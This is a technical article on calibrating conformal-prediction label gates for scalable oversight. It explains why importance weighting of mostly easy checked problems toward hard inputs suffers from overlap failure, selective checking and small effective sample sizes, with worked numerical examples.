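# Overlap failure and weight degeneracy when easy calibration data are reweighted toward hard inputs

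## How a label gate is calibrated, and why checked problems are mostly easy

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, and correct labels are expensive in specialist subjects. A developer can save money by having a weaker overseer, such as a smaller model or a person working quickly, propose the labels, but some of them will be wrong. A label gate is a rule for deciding which of these labels may enter the training data. For each problem, it either accepts the overseer's label or defers the problem to a more expensive check, such as review by an expert. Label gates are part of scalable oversight, the supervision of models on tasks that their supervisors have trouble judging.

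Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can set the gate's strictness. It returns a set of candidate labels, constructed to contain the true label with a probability that the user chooses in advance. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the size of that set to decide who labels an image. If the set has one member, the system accepts the model's label. If it has several, the system passes the image to the human expert with the best record of telling those candidates apart. The label gate similarly accepts the overseer's label if the set contains only that label, and otherwise defers.

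The method sets the gate's strictness using a calibration set, a collection of problems with checked answers. The stated probability is reliable only if those problems resemble the ones the gate will be used on. But people mostly check easy problems, because those are the ones they can check, and then want labels for much harder ones. The standard fix is to give more weight to the few hard problems in the calibration set, and whether it works depends on how many there are.

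### From scores to a threshold

Suppose a developer has m = 1,000 checked multiple-choice problems with four options each. The developer must supply a nonconformity score s(x, y) that is larger when candidate label y fits problem x less well, such as one minus the overseer's probability for y. Any score is valid as long as the developer fixes it without looking at the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes split conformal prediction, which then proceeds as follows.

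1. Compute the score of the true label for each checked problem. Call these S₁, …, Sₘ.
2. Choose α, the share of misses to tolerate, say 10%.
3. Sort the scores and take as the threshold q̂ the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new problem, put into the prediction set every candidate label whose score is at most q̂.

With 1,000 problems and α = 10%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, a candidate stays in the set when the overseer gives it a probability of at least 30%. On a problem where the overseer's probabilities are 85, 10, 3 and 2%, only one label stays in the set, so the gate accepts it. If the probabilities are 50, 40, 6 and 4%, two labels stay and the gate defers.

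The coverage guarantee requires the 1,000 checked problems and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The score of the new problem's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, ties aside. It is among the lowest 901 with probability 901/1,001, a little over 90%, and the true label is in the set exactly when that happens. The guarantee holds even if the overseer is poor, but a poor overseer raises the threshold and makes the sets larger, so the gate defers more problems.

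The m + 1 in step 3 counts the new problem too. Adding a score of infinity to the list and taking the 90% quantile of the longer list gives the same threshold. The infinity stands in for the new problem's unknown score, and it becomes important once the problems have unequal weights.

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the test problem. But a developer has one calibration set and may apply its threshold to a hundred thousand problems, and so will care more about training-conditional coverage, the coverage of that one threshold. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that training-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean about 1 − α and variance about α(1 − α)/(m + 2). At m = 1,000 and α = 10%, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, and roughly one calibration set in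 fifty gives coverage below 88%. With ten checked problems, the standard deviation would be almost nine points. A developer who wants more assurance about a single threshold can run the procedure at a stricter nominal level. For m = 1,000, a nominal 91.5% gives true coverage of at least 90% for about 95 calibration sets in every 100.

### Coverage and the error rate among accepted labels

Marginal coverage alone does not bound the error rate among the labels that the gate accepts. An accepted label can be wrong only if the set missed the true label, so at most a share α of all problems are accepted with a wrong label. The error rate among accepted labels is the share of problems accepted with a wrong label divided by the share accepted overall. If α is 10% and the gate accepts 20% of a batch, as many as half of the accepted labels could be wrong without violating the coverage guarantee. An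 overseer that is confidently mistaken on hard problems would push the error rate toward this limit, because its errors would fall on the problems where only one label remains in the set.

Other gates aim at the accepted labels directly. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, built one for language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Their gate accepts a verdict when an uncertainty score falls below a threshold, and it finds the threshold by keeping a budget on the calibration set: each correct accepted verdict counts −α, each wrong one counts 1 − α, and the total must be −1 or lower. At α = 10%, ten accepted verdicts without an error are the least evidence that will open the gate. On the benchmark MT-Bench a judge with 7 billion parameters was wrong in 26.9% of all its verdicts. The gate kept 24.6% of them, with an error rate of 9.7%. (Badshah and colleagues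 use the word "coverage" for that share of accepted verdicts, which is a different thing from coverage of the true label.)

Conformal Labeling, the method in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), compares the uncertainty of each proposed label with the uncertainties of calibration items that the model got wrong. It accepts labels that are unusually certain by comparison, with a correction for testing many labels at once. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with a target of 5%, 4.72% of the labels it accepted were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another method.

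These two are the more direct tools for someone who wants clean training data. Easy calibration problems are still a difficulty, though, because the guarantees of both tools also require calibration and test problems to be exchangeable. Badshah and colleagues list distribution shift among their limitations. Huang and colleagues meet the condition by drawing the calibration set at random from the pool of problems to be labelled and having people label it, which they reasonably call affordable for a small set. This works as long as people can label every problem drawn.

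### Who checks what

Developers often cannot check the labels on hard problems, or can do so only with many hours of expert work. The best figure on the time required comes from *Hard2Verify*, for which Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematicians to grade 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The grading took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution. A label gate would need less time, because it only has to establish whether a label is right, while these graders marked every step and each solution went through three rounds of review. Still, most of the problems (78.5% of the sample) were open-ended and had no short final answer that a program could compare with a key. A developer who relies on automatic answer matching will therefore end up with a calibration set of short-answer problems, and the open-ended problems left out will include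 many of the hardest.

Existing datasets also tend to contain more easy items than hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found this in the four question-answering datasets it used, and attributed it to the difficulty of collecting hard data. Its selection of science and mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU had 603 at college level and 1,143 at high-school level. That imbalance of about two to one is mild, but these are exam questions, which already had written answers. The imbalance is likely to be larger for problems that don't.

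If a developer keeps a problem for calibration only when a model has approved an answer to it, the calibration set tilts further toward easy problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested language models as verifiers on problems sorted into four groups by difficulty. The verifiers recognised correct answers more often as the problems got easier, while their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. Correct answers to hard problems will therefore be rejected more often than correct answers to easy ones.

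A gate's threshold computed from easy problems can be too low for hard ones, however well the underlying model generalises. The threshold is a quantile of scores, so it will be too low if the true labels of hard problems get higher scores than those of easy problems. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems, recovering 70 to 100% of the benefit, but that finding is about training, not thresholds. It is also disputed, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites several studies in which hard examples helped more.

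### Weighting the checked problems

Let e(x) be the probability that somebody checks problem x, and let c be the fraction of the pool that gets checked. By Bayes' formula, a kind of problem with share π(x) in the pool has share π(x)e(x)/c in the calibration set of checked problems. Its share of the pool is therefore c/e(x) times its share of the calibration set, so weighting each checked problem in proportion to 1/e(x) makes the calibration set represent the pool.

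Lei and Candès (2020) worked this out for medical and social experiments in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. In that setting, e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x receives a treatment, and the outcome under treatment is observed only for people who receive it. They also give the weight when the target is the untreated people, which is (1 − e(x))/e(x). This second formula is the right one for a gate that labels only the unchecked problems in a pool, but the two hardly differ when checkers reach a small fraction of every kind of problem. The same reasoning applies wherever outcomes are missing. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) restates the general missing-data problem in these terms, and *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) applies the weights to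 experiments that lose participants.

The developer should worry about the weight 1/e(x) because it grows without limit as e(x), the chance of a check, approaches zero. Halving that chance from 80% to 40% raises the weight from 1.25 to 2.5, but halving it from 0.02% to 0.01% raises the weight from 5,000 to 10,000. When e(x) is zero, there are no checked problems of that kind to weight, which violates the condition called positivity or overlap.

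In general, the calibration problems come from a distribution P, and the problems the gate will face come from a target distribution Q. Each calibration problem x is weighted by the likelihood ratio v(x), which is how many times more probable x is under Q than under P. This weighting corrects only for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs differs between P and Q but the distribution of labels given the input stays the same.

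For problems with a single right answer, that condition holds trivially if the weights use the full text of each problem, since the text fixes the label whether or not anyone checks it. But nobody can estimate v(x) for every possible text, so in practice the weights depend on something coarse, such as whether a problem is easy or hard. The checked hard problems must then have the same distribution of scores as the unchecked ones. A verifier that approves only the answers it recognises can break this, because it selects the more tractable hard problems, and reweighting the hard group as a whole can't correct for that selection.

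Where covariate shift does hold, the remedy is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the m calibration scores, and the fictitious score at infinity, the same probability mass of 1/(m + 1). The weighted version changes the masses. For a new problem x:

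1. Add up the weights of all the calibration problems and of x itself: V = v(x₁) + … + v(xₘ) + v(x).
2. Give calibration score Sᵢ the mass v(xᵢ)/V, and put the remaining mass v(x)/V at infinity.
3. Let q̂(x) be the smallest score at which the accumulated mass reaches 1 − α. If the calibration scores together never reach it, q̂(x) is infinite.
4. Keep every candidate label with a score of at most q̂(x).

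The threshold now varies from one new problem to the next, because v(x) enters the total. If a new problem has a large weight, a lot of the mass is at infinity, which raises the threshold for that problem. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the threshold, so a developer does not need the constant c above, which is rarely known.

If the developer knows v, and if Q puts no probability on inputs that P rules out, the resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for a problem drawn from Q. The proof follows the ranking argument, except that when the m + 1 problems are shuffled together, each one's chance of being the new problem is proportional to its v instead of equal for all. The new score therefore behaves like a draw from the weighted list. The guarantee is still marginal, but the Beta distribution that describes how coverage varies between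 calibration sets applies only to the equal-weight case.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, they drew a test set that favoured some conditions over others and aimed for 90% coverage. The unweighted method covered 82.2%, and weighting with the true likelihood ratio raised this to 90.8%. In practice one has to estimate the ratio, so they also trained a classifier to tell test inputs from calibration inputs and used its odds as the weight, which gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting, because unequal weights lower the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted points that would give the same precision. These results are encouraging, but the test was an easy one. The shifted test points came from the same body of measurements as the calibration points,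 so there was little risk of test inputs with no counterpart in the calibration data.

### A batch that is half hard

The imbalance under a label gate can be much more severe. Suppose a pool holds 100,000 problems, half easy and half hard, and checkers get through 990 easy ones and 10 hard ones. The chance of being checked is then 1.98% for an easy problem and 0.02% for a hard one. Hard problems make up 1% of the calibration set but 50% of the target, so each hard problem gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each easy one gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. In a more extreme case, hard problems make up only 0.1% of the calibration distribution P, so a calibration set of 1,000 problems contains one hard problem on average.

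| | Base case | Harsher variant |
|---|---|---|
| Checked problems (m) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard share under P | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hard problems in the calibration set | 10 | 1 on average |
| Hard share under Q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a hard problem | 50 | 500 |
| Weight of an easy problem | about 0.505 | about 0.5005 |

Suppose for simplicity that the true labels of hard problems always score higher than those of easy ones. Without weights, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to an easy problem. The sets then contain the true label for about 91% of easy problems and none of the hard ones. This averages to the guaranteed 90% over P, but to about 45% over the batch that the gate will label.

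When the weights are applied and the new problem is hard, the total V is 1,050, made up of 500 for the ten hard calibration problems, 500 for the 990 easy ones and 50 for the new problem. Each hard calibration score carries 4.8% of the mass, and so does the point at infinity. At α = 10%, at most 10% of the mass may lie above the threshold. The point at infinity accounts for almost half of that, so one hard score can lie above the threshold but not two. The threshold is therefore the ninth-lowest of the ten hard scores, and the same calculation for a new easy problem gives the same threshold. A new hard problem scores at or below it with probability 9/11, about 82%, and every easy problem scores below it. The average over the batch is 91%, so the guarantee holds, but it now depends on the score of one hard problem out of a thousand checked problems.

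In the harsher variant, suppose the calibration set does contain its one hard problem. That problem has a weight of 500, the easy ones have a combined weight of 500, and a new hard problem adds another 500. A third of the total weight is then at infinity, far more than the 10% allowance. The threshold for every hard problem is therefore infinite, so all four labels stay in the set and the gate defers.

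## Checking whether the calibration set reaches the hard inputs

In the harsher variant, a calibration set of 1,000 problems contains no hard problem about 37% of the time. A developer who finds none therefore can't tell from the calibration set whether checkers reach hard problems rarely or never. Weighting can work with enough checks if checkers reach hard problems even rarely, but it can't work if they never do.

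Positivity is the condition that separates them. Angelopoulos and colleagues state it formally as Q being absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any set of inputs with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The reverse is not required. Checked problems of a kind that the gate will never face do no harm, since their weight is zero.

The table shows how overlap worsens as hard problems become rarer under P, when they make up half of the target.

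| Hard share under P | Weight of a hard problem | Chance of no hard problem among 1,000 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | practically zero | adequate |
| 1% (base case) | 50 | 0.004% | near violation |
| 0.1% (harsher variant) | 500 | 37% | severe near violation |
| 0% | undefined | 100% | no support |

Positivity holds in the first three rows, and no sharp line divides adequate overlap from a near violation. Statisticians often make a stronger assumption, that every unit's chance of treatment lies between some η and 1 − η. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) call this strict overlap in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. Only the lower limit matters for a label gate. If checkers reach every kind of problem with probability at least ε, and a fraction c of the pool overall, no weight exceeds c/ε. This bound is 1%/0.02% = 50 in the base case. The harsher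 variant also has a bound, but it is 500, so having a bound isn't much reassurance by itself.

If difficulty varies continuously, the weights may have no upper bound. Suppose tractability t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the pool, and the chance of a check is proportional to t. The weight is then 1/(2t). Positivity holds, but the average squared weight under P is infinite, and larger and larger weights will appear as the calibration set grows. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) treats weights with an infinite second moment separately, with different limit theorems.

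Overlap can fail in a second place if the gate will label a later batch instead of the pool the checkers drew from. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) show that the correct weight is then the product of two ratios, one for the change in population and one for selective checking. If the next batch is 80% hard, a hard problem's weight rises from 50 to 50 × 0.8/0.5 = 80.

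### Two worlds with the same data

Let L(x) be the overseer's average error on problems of kind x. The average error over the target is the sum of Q(x)L(x). Since Q(x) = P(x)v(x) wherever P(x) is positive, this equals the sum of P(x)v(x)L(x), which the developer can estimate from checked problems. This step assumes that P(x) is positive wherever Q(x) is, and that L(x) is the same for checked and unchecked problems.

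Suppose the first assumption fails because nobody ever checks a hard problem. In one possible world the overseer is right on 95% of hard problems, and in another on 35%. The developer has the same checked easy problems, unlabelled hard problems and proposed labels in both worlds, so any procedure produces the same gate in both. If that gate accepts every hard label, 5% of them are wrong in the first world and 65% in the second. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift on the inputs they share with P because that assumption does not constrain labels outside the source data, as *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out.

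Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, turned this argument into a theorem about language models that judge answers. Such a judge gives each answer a probability of being correct. It is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. This sense of "calibrated" differs from the one in "calibration set". They proved that no procedure using labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration on the target without restrictions on how target labels depend on inputs and scores.

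The proof is short. Let every target case have the same input and the same score. In world A the answer is correct with probability 1/4, and in world B with probability 3/4. The procedure sees identical data in both worlds, so it must return the same number q. Its error is the distance from q to 1/4 in one world and to 3/4 in the other. Those two points are 1/2 apart, so the larger error is at least 1/4, whatever q is. (Moving the worlds to probabilities of 0 and 1 would raise this to 1/2.)

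Unlike a single number, a prediction set can be valid in both worlds by containing every label, but then the gate defers all the hard problems. To avoid this, the developer needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions, the source distribution and the target inputs together leave a single possible distribution of target labels given inputs.

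Overlap and unchanged labels are together enough for reweighting. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) observes that without overlap, learning from selectively observed outcomes typically requires strong assumptions about functional form. For example, a developer might assume that the overseer's error rate rises linearly with difficulty and extend the line beyond the hardest checked problem. I would be reluctant to use that line to choose labels for a training set, because no checked problem tests the extended part.

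Overlap alone is also not enough. The theorem does not restrict the target labels, so it applies even when the calibration set contains many hard problems. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that nobody can verify the assumption of unchanged labels without target labels.

### Estimating the weights and looking at the tail

The practical check of overlap needs no new labels.

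1. Choose features that describe difficulty and exist for checked and unchecked problems alike, such as topic, answer format and how often repeated answers from the overseer agree. The time an expert took to check a problem won't do.
2. Draw a sample of target inputs. No amount of labelled source data can replace it, according to an impossibility theorem in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).
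3. Train a classifier to tell target inputs from calibration inputs. Let r(x) be its estimated probability that x came from the target, preferably computed for problems outside its training data.
4. Let ρ be the share of target inputs in the classifier's training data, and convert its odds into weights:

   v̂(x) = (1 − ρ)/ρ × r(x)/(1 − r(x))

The first factor corrects for how many calibration and target inputs the developer collected. With 1,000 of each in the base case, the calibration set has 10 hard problems and the target set has about 500. The odds that a hard problem came from the target set are therefore about 50, the factor is 1, and the weight is about 50. With 9,000 target inputs, the odds rise to about 450 but the factor falls to 1/9, so the weight stays the same. Leaving out the factor doesn't change the conformal threshold, but the weights are then no longer likelihood ratios.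 True likelihood ratios have a mean of 1 under P, so if the estimated weights have a mean far from 1 on the calibration set, something is wrong.

The conversion is very sensitive to small errors when r(x) is close to 1. A probability of 98% gives odds of 49, 99% gives 99, and 99.8% gives 499, so an error of one or two points in the classifier can multiply a weight by ten. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests as the classifier on their wing-noise data, the estimated probability was exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the weight infinite. They avoided this by keeping all the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which is a reasonable numerical fix but limits the odds to 99. In the harsher variant with equal samples, the correct odds are 500, so a developer who copied this setting would get at most about a fifth of the correct value.

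Computing the weights of target inputs is also important, because the calibration weights can look healthy even when the calibration and target inputs don't overlap. If the classifier separates the two samples completely, the extreme weights all belong to target inputs, and the calibration inputs may have nearly equal weights. For example, Afrin and Shihab's classifier separated source from target text almost perfectly, yet the clipped weights on 24 calibration items gave an effective sample size of 23.9.

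The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor summary too. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can be more accurate than 1 − η, so very high accuracy rules out good overlap, but moderate accuracy doesn't establish it. With equal samples and difficulty as the only feature, the best possible classifier is right 74.5% of the time in the base case, where the weight is 50; 74.95% in the harsher variant, where the weight is 500; and 75% when no hard problem has any chance of being checked, where the weight is undefined.

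Simple counts are more informative. Suppose the ten checked hard problems of the base case divide by answer format as follows.

| Band | Share of target | Checked problems | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 990 | about 0.505 |
| Hard, short answer | 20% | 9 | about 22 |
| Hard, open-ended | 30% | 1 | 300 |

A developer who used only the easy and hard bands would have given all ten hard problems a weight of 50. The single open-ended problem would then carry 5% of the weight, although such problems make up 30% of the target. Comparing weighted feature shares with target shares is a good test of any proposed weights, and should include features the weights didn't use. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops a formal version of this test for a stream of incoming target inputs, to run before the weights are used to compute the conformal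 threshold.

Without these checks, reweighting can move coverage further from its nominal level. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested weights from logistic regression on unusual molecules. The average gap between actual and nominal coverage fell from 41 to 7 percentage points on one dataset but rose from 18.5 to 30 on another.

### More features, less overlap

The table above is a reason to add more features, because checked and unchecked problems are more likely to have the same distribution of scores if they match on topic, format and length. But each new feature spreads the ten hard problems over more cells. With two formats and ten topics there are twenty hard cells, so at least ten must be empty.

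D'Amour and colleagues describe the same tension in causal inference. Adding covariates makes it more plausible that treatment is as good as random among people with the same covariates, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, which worsens overlap. They show that if features aren't strongly correlated, strict overlap with a fixed η requires the average difference in feature means between the two groups to shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of features, so with hundreds of features the groups have to be almost identical on average.

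Small differences between the target problems and the checked ones can multiply into very large weights, even when no single difference looks alarming. If independent yes-or-no features are each present in 60% of target problems and 40% of checked ones, a problem with one such feature is 1.5 times as common in the target. A problem with ten of them has a weight of about 58, and a problem with twenty has a weight of about 3,300. A classifier trained on the full text of the problems can pick up many differences of this kind.

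The developer can partly solve the overlap problem by basing the weights only on features that matter for the outcome. D'Amour and colleagues discuss an assumption under which it is enough to have overlap in a summary that captures everything the features reveal about the outcome. For a label gate, the outcome is the nonconformity score of the true label. The month in which a problem entered the pool may predict very well whether anyone checked it, but the developer should leave it out if it has no bearing on the score. However, the developer has to learn from only ten hard problems which features predict the scores of such problems.

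### When checkers pick the tractable hard problems

Tibshirani and colleagues point out that when two populations differ only in the distribution of some low-dimensional variable, the weights can be computed from that variable's likelihood ratio alone. The difficulty band doesn't meet this condition if checkers finish mainly the more tractable hard problems, because the populations then also differ within a band.

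Mistral, for example, started with about 699,000 mathematics problems when it chose training data for its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025). It removed incomplete problems, as well as proofs and multi-part problems, whose answers are difficult to verify. This left 501,000. It then had a model attempt each problem 16 times and dropped those the model never solved, those it solved too easily, and those where most of its attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference. This left 38,000. These filters make sense for training, but a calibration set built the same way would contain no proofs, and every hard problem in it would be one that the model had solved at least once.

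Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that an earlier decision reveals for only some cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to verification bias in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy are biased because only selected patients receive the definitive test.

Suppose the overseer is right on 98% of easy problems, 90% of the hard problems that checkers finished, and 60% of the other hard problems. Weighting gives the hard band its correct share of one half, but it applies the error rate of the checked hard problems to the whole band. The estimated accuracy over the whole batch is then 94%, while the true figure is 79%, because nearly all hard problems are unchecked. If the gate accepted all 100,000 labels, the developer would expect 6,000 errors and get about 21,000. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance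 Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, found a similar effect in regression. When a model can't represent the true function, its fit converges to the best approximation for the weighted population.

Fairly modest selection can produce this gap. The error rate among checked problems equals the true error rate plus Cov(p, ℓ)/π, where p is a problem's chance of being checked, ℓ is 1 if the overseer errs and 0 otherwise, and π is the average of p. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) derives the corresponding term for conformal coverage when only some outcomes are observed. Here the true error rate in the hard band is 40% and the checked rate is 10%, so the covariance term is −30 points. The overseer is right 9 times for each error among checked problems and 1.5 times for each error across the whole band. Checkers were therefore six times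 as likely to finish checking a problem the overseer got right as one it got wrong. A verifier that mostly approves answers it recognises could easily produce that difference.

More checks of the same kind would not help. With a thousand checked hard problems, the calibration set would have no extreme weights and would pass every overlap test, but the 90% estimate for the hard band would only become more precise.

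If the selection depends on something the developer has recorded, adding that feature to the weights can correct for it. If it depends on something unrecorded, such as whether a solution looked familiar to the checker, the data give only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for decision-makers who see more than the recorded covariates. The range depends on how much selection the developer assumes. If the 90% is exact and checkers favoured either kind of problem by a factor of at most two, accuracy on hard problems lies between 82% and 95%. With a factor of up to six, it lies between 60% and 98%.

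Developers should also record the checks that people abandoned. If checkers drew 25 hard problems at random, settled 10 and found the overseer right on 9 of those, its accuracy on all 25 is between 36% and 96%. That range is wide, but it is less misleading than 90%, which leaves out the 15 abandoned problems.

### Four explanations for a failed correction

Suppose the developer later gets labels for some target problems and finds that the weighted gate performs badly. Afrin and Shihab argue that this failure alone does not show that labels depend on inputs differently in the target, because estimated and clipped weights can fail for at least four reasons.

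| Explanation | How it could arise in a label gate | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given inputs have changed | Checkers finished only the tractable hard problems | Scores of randomly drawn hard problems, compared with checked ones in the same band |
| Support is missing | The calibration set excludes proofs | Counts per band, and target inputs with r(x) near 1 |
| The ratio is misspecified | The classifier lacks a relevant feature or limits its probabilities | Weighted feature shares against target shares |
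| Samples are small or regularisation is strong | One or two hard scores set the threshold, or the classifier shrinks all weights towards equality | How far the threshold moves when the developer resamples the data or refits the classifier |

Several of these can be true at once, and they need different remedies. More checks from the same process help with small samples but not with missing support, and a better classifier cannot correct for changed labels. The choice of features can also change which row a failure belongs in. Ulichney and Coston note that hidden selection looks like a change in labels given the recorded inputs. If the developer records the feature behind the selection, however, the same failure may become missing support. A developer can investigate missing support and most forms of misspecification with unlabelled inputs alone, so it makes sense to start there. Changed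 labels are the only explanation that a developer cannot test without checking hard problems from the target.

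## Measuring how much calibration data survives the weighting

Unequal weights reduce precision even when overlap holds and every weight is correct. In the base case, the 990 easy problems contribute very little to the threshold. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size (ESS), which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

### Deriving the effective sample size

For a cut-off score t, let Zᵢ be 1 if the true label of checked problem i has a score of at most t, and 0 otherwise. The weighted share of scores that are at most t is ΣwᵢZᵢ/Σwᵢ. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, repeat a simple derivation from a textbook by Art Owen. The derivation treats the weights as fixed and the Zᵢ as independent, with the same variance σ².

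1. The variance of the weighted share is σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)².
2. The variance of an ordinary average of n such values is σ²/n.
3. The two variances are equal when n = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², and this n is the ESS.

The ESS equals m when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one problem has nearly all the weight. In the base case, the ten weights of 50 and the 990 weights of 0.505 add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to about 25,253. The ESS is therefore 1,000²/25,253, or 39.6.

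The ESS also equals m times the squared mean weight, divided by the mean squared weight. Likelihood ratios have a mean of 1 under P, so for large m the ESS is close to m/K², where K² is the mean of v² under P. K² also equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of Q from P, which is the mean of (v − 1)² under P and is zero when P and Q are the same. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that ESS/m converges to 1/K² whenever K² is finite.

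| | Base case | Harsher variant |
|---|---|---|
| K² | 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505² ≈ 25.25 | 0.001 × 500² + 0.999 × 0.5005² ≈ 250.25 |
| m/K² for m = 1,000 | 39.6 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation of coverage at 90%, if scores and weights are unrelated | 4.8 points | 15 points |

With 1,000 equally weighted problems, the standard deviation would be just under one point. In the harsher variant, a developer who reports a calibration set of 1,000 problems has only about as much precision as four equally weighted problems would give.

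### Why more easy problems hardly help

Suppose the calibration set has n_hard hard problems and n_easy easy ones, and hard problems make up a share q of the target. The weights should give the hard band a total of q and the easy band a total of 1 − q, so each hard problem gets q/n_hard and each easy one gets (1 − q)/n_easy. These weights add up to 1. The ESS is therefore one over the sum of their squares:

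ESS = 1 / (q²/n_hard + (1 − q)²/n_easy)

The ESS cannot exceed n_hard/q², however many easy problems the developer adds. With ten hard problems and q = 0.5, the limit is 40, and the base case is already at 39.6. Checking 1,000 more easy problems would raise the ESS to only 39.8, while checking ten more hard ones would raise it to 78.4.

The developer has to recompute the weights after adding problems, because the calibration distribution has changed. If the developer added 1,000 easy problems but kept the old weights of 50 and 0.505, the ESS would come out at 89, which looks like a large improvement. But the hard problems would then carry only a third of the total weight instead of half, so the threshold would be a more precise estimate for the wrong mix of problems.

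For more than two bands, the ESS is the reciprocal of a sum over bands, where each band's term is its squared target share divided by its number of checked problems. In the earlier example, splitting the hard band into nine short-answer problems and one open-ended problem lowers the ESS from 39.6 to 10.6. The open-ended problem represents 30% of the target, so its term is 0.3²/1 = 0.09, which is 95% of the sum.

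Maia Polo and Vicente prove that the population ESS cannot rise when the weights use more features. In the earlier example, each independent feature is present in 60% of target problems and 40% of checked ones, and multiplies K² by about 1.17. The ESS of 1,000 checked problems is therefore 857 with one feature, 214 with ten and 46 with twenty. But a higher ESS does not justify leaving out a feature that affects the scores.

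### When heavy weights fall on high scores

Kish's formula assumes that a problem's weight has no bearing on its score. This is false in the base case, where hard problems have both the largest weights and the highest scores. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives the large-sample variance of the threshold's coverage without this assumption. For a miss rate of α, it can be written as

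[α²K² + (1 − 2α)αA] / m,

where A is the average weight of the target problems whose true labels fall outside the prediction set. If misses are spread evenly over all kinds of problem, A equals K², because K² is also the average weight over the whole target. The variance is then α(1 − α)K²/m, in agreement with an ESS of m/K².

In the base case, the sets miss only hard problems, so A is 50, about twice K². The standard deviation of coverage is then 6.5 points instead of 4.8, so the 1,000 checked problems give only as much precision as about 21 equally weighted ones, rather than 40.

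The same paper isolates this effect with three shifts that have the same K² of 16/7 but place the heavy weights differently. The score is the size of a prediction error, which tends to grow with an input x. One shift gives more weight to large x, its mirror image gives more weight to small x, and the third depends on a second input unrelated to the score. The table gives results for 2,000 calibration points and 90% coverage. I converted each variance into the number of equally weighted points that would produce it.

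| Where the heavy weights fall | ESS by Kish's formula | Variance of coverage, times m | Equivalent number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On large scores | 875 | 0.246 | 732 |
| On a feature unrelated to the score | 875 | 0.206 | 874 |
| On small scores | 875 | 0.114 | 1,579 |

Simulations with 20,000 calibration sets matched these variances almost exactly. Kish's formula is therefore wrong in a predictable direction. Label gates usually belong in the top row, because the overseer tends to give the true label a low probability on problems that people rarely check.

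Elvira and colleagues object to the ESS more broadly. They define the true effective size as a ratio of variances for the particular quantity being estimated. Deriving the usual formula from that ratio requires ignoring bias, applying two approximations, and dropping any dependence on the quantity or the sampled points. The result always lies between 1 and the number of points, so it can't show that a variance is infinite.

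Two of their examples matter for a label gate. In the first, the sampling and target distributions are identical, so all the weights are 1 and the ESS is at its maximum. The relative error in estimating the probability of a rare event still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. A calibration set that matches the target perfectly can likewise provide almost no information about a kind of problem that makes up 0.1% of it. In the second, the sample consists of copies of a single point, and the ESS is again at its maximum. If the ten hard problems in the base case were all variants of one exercise, the ESS would still be 39.6.

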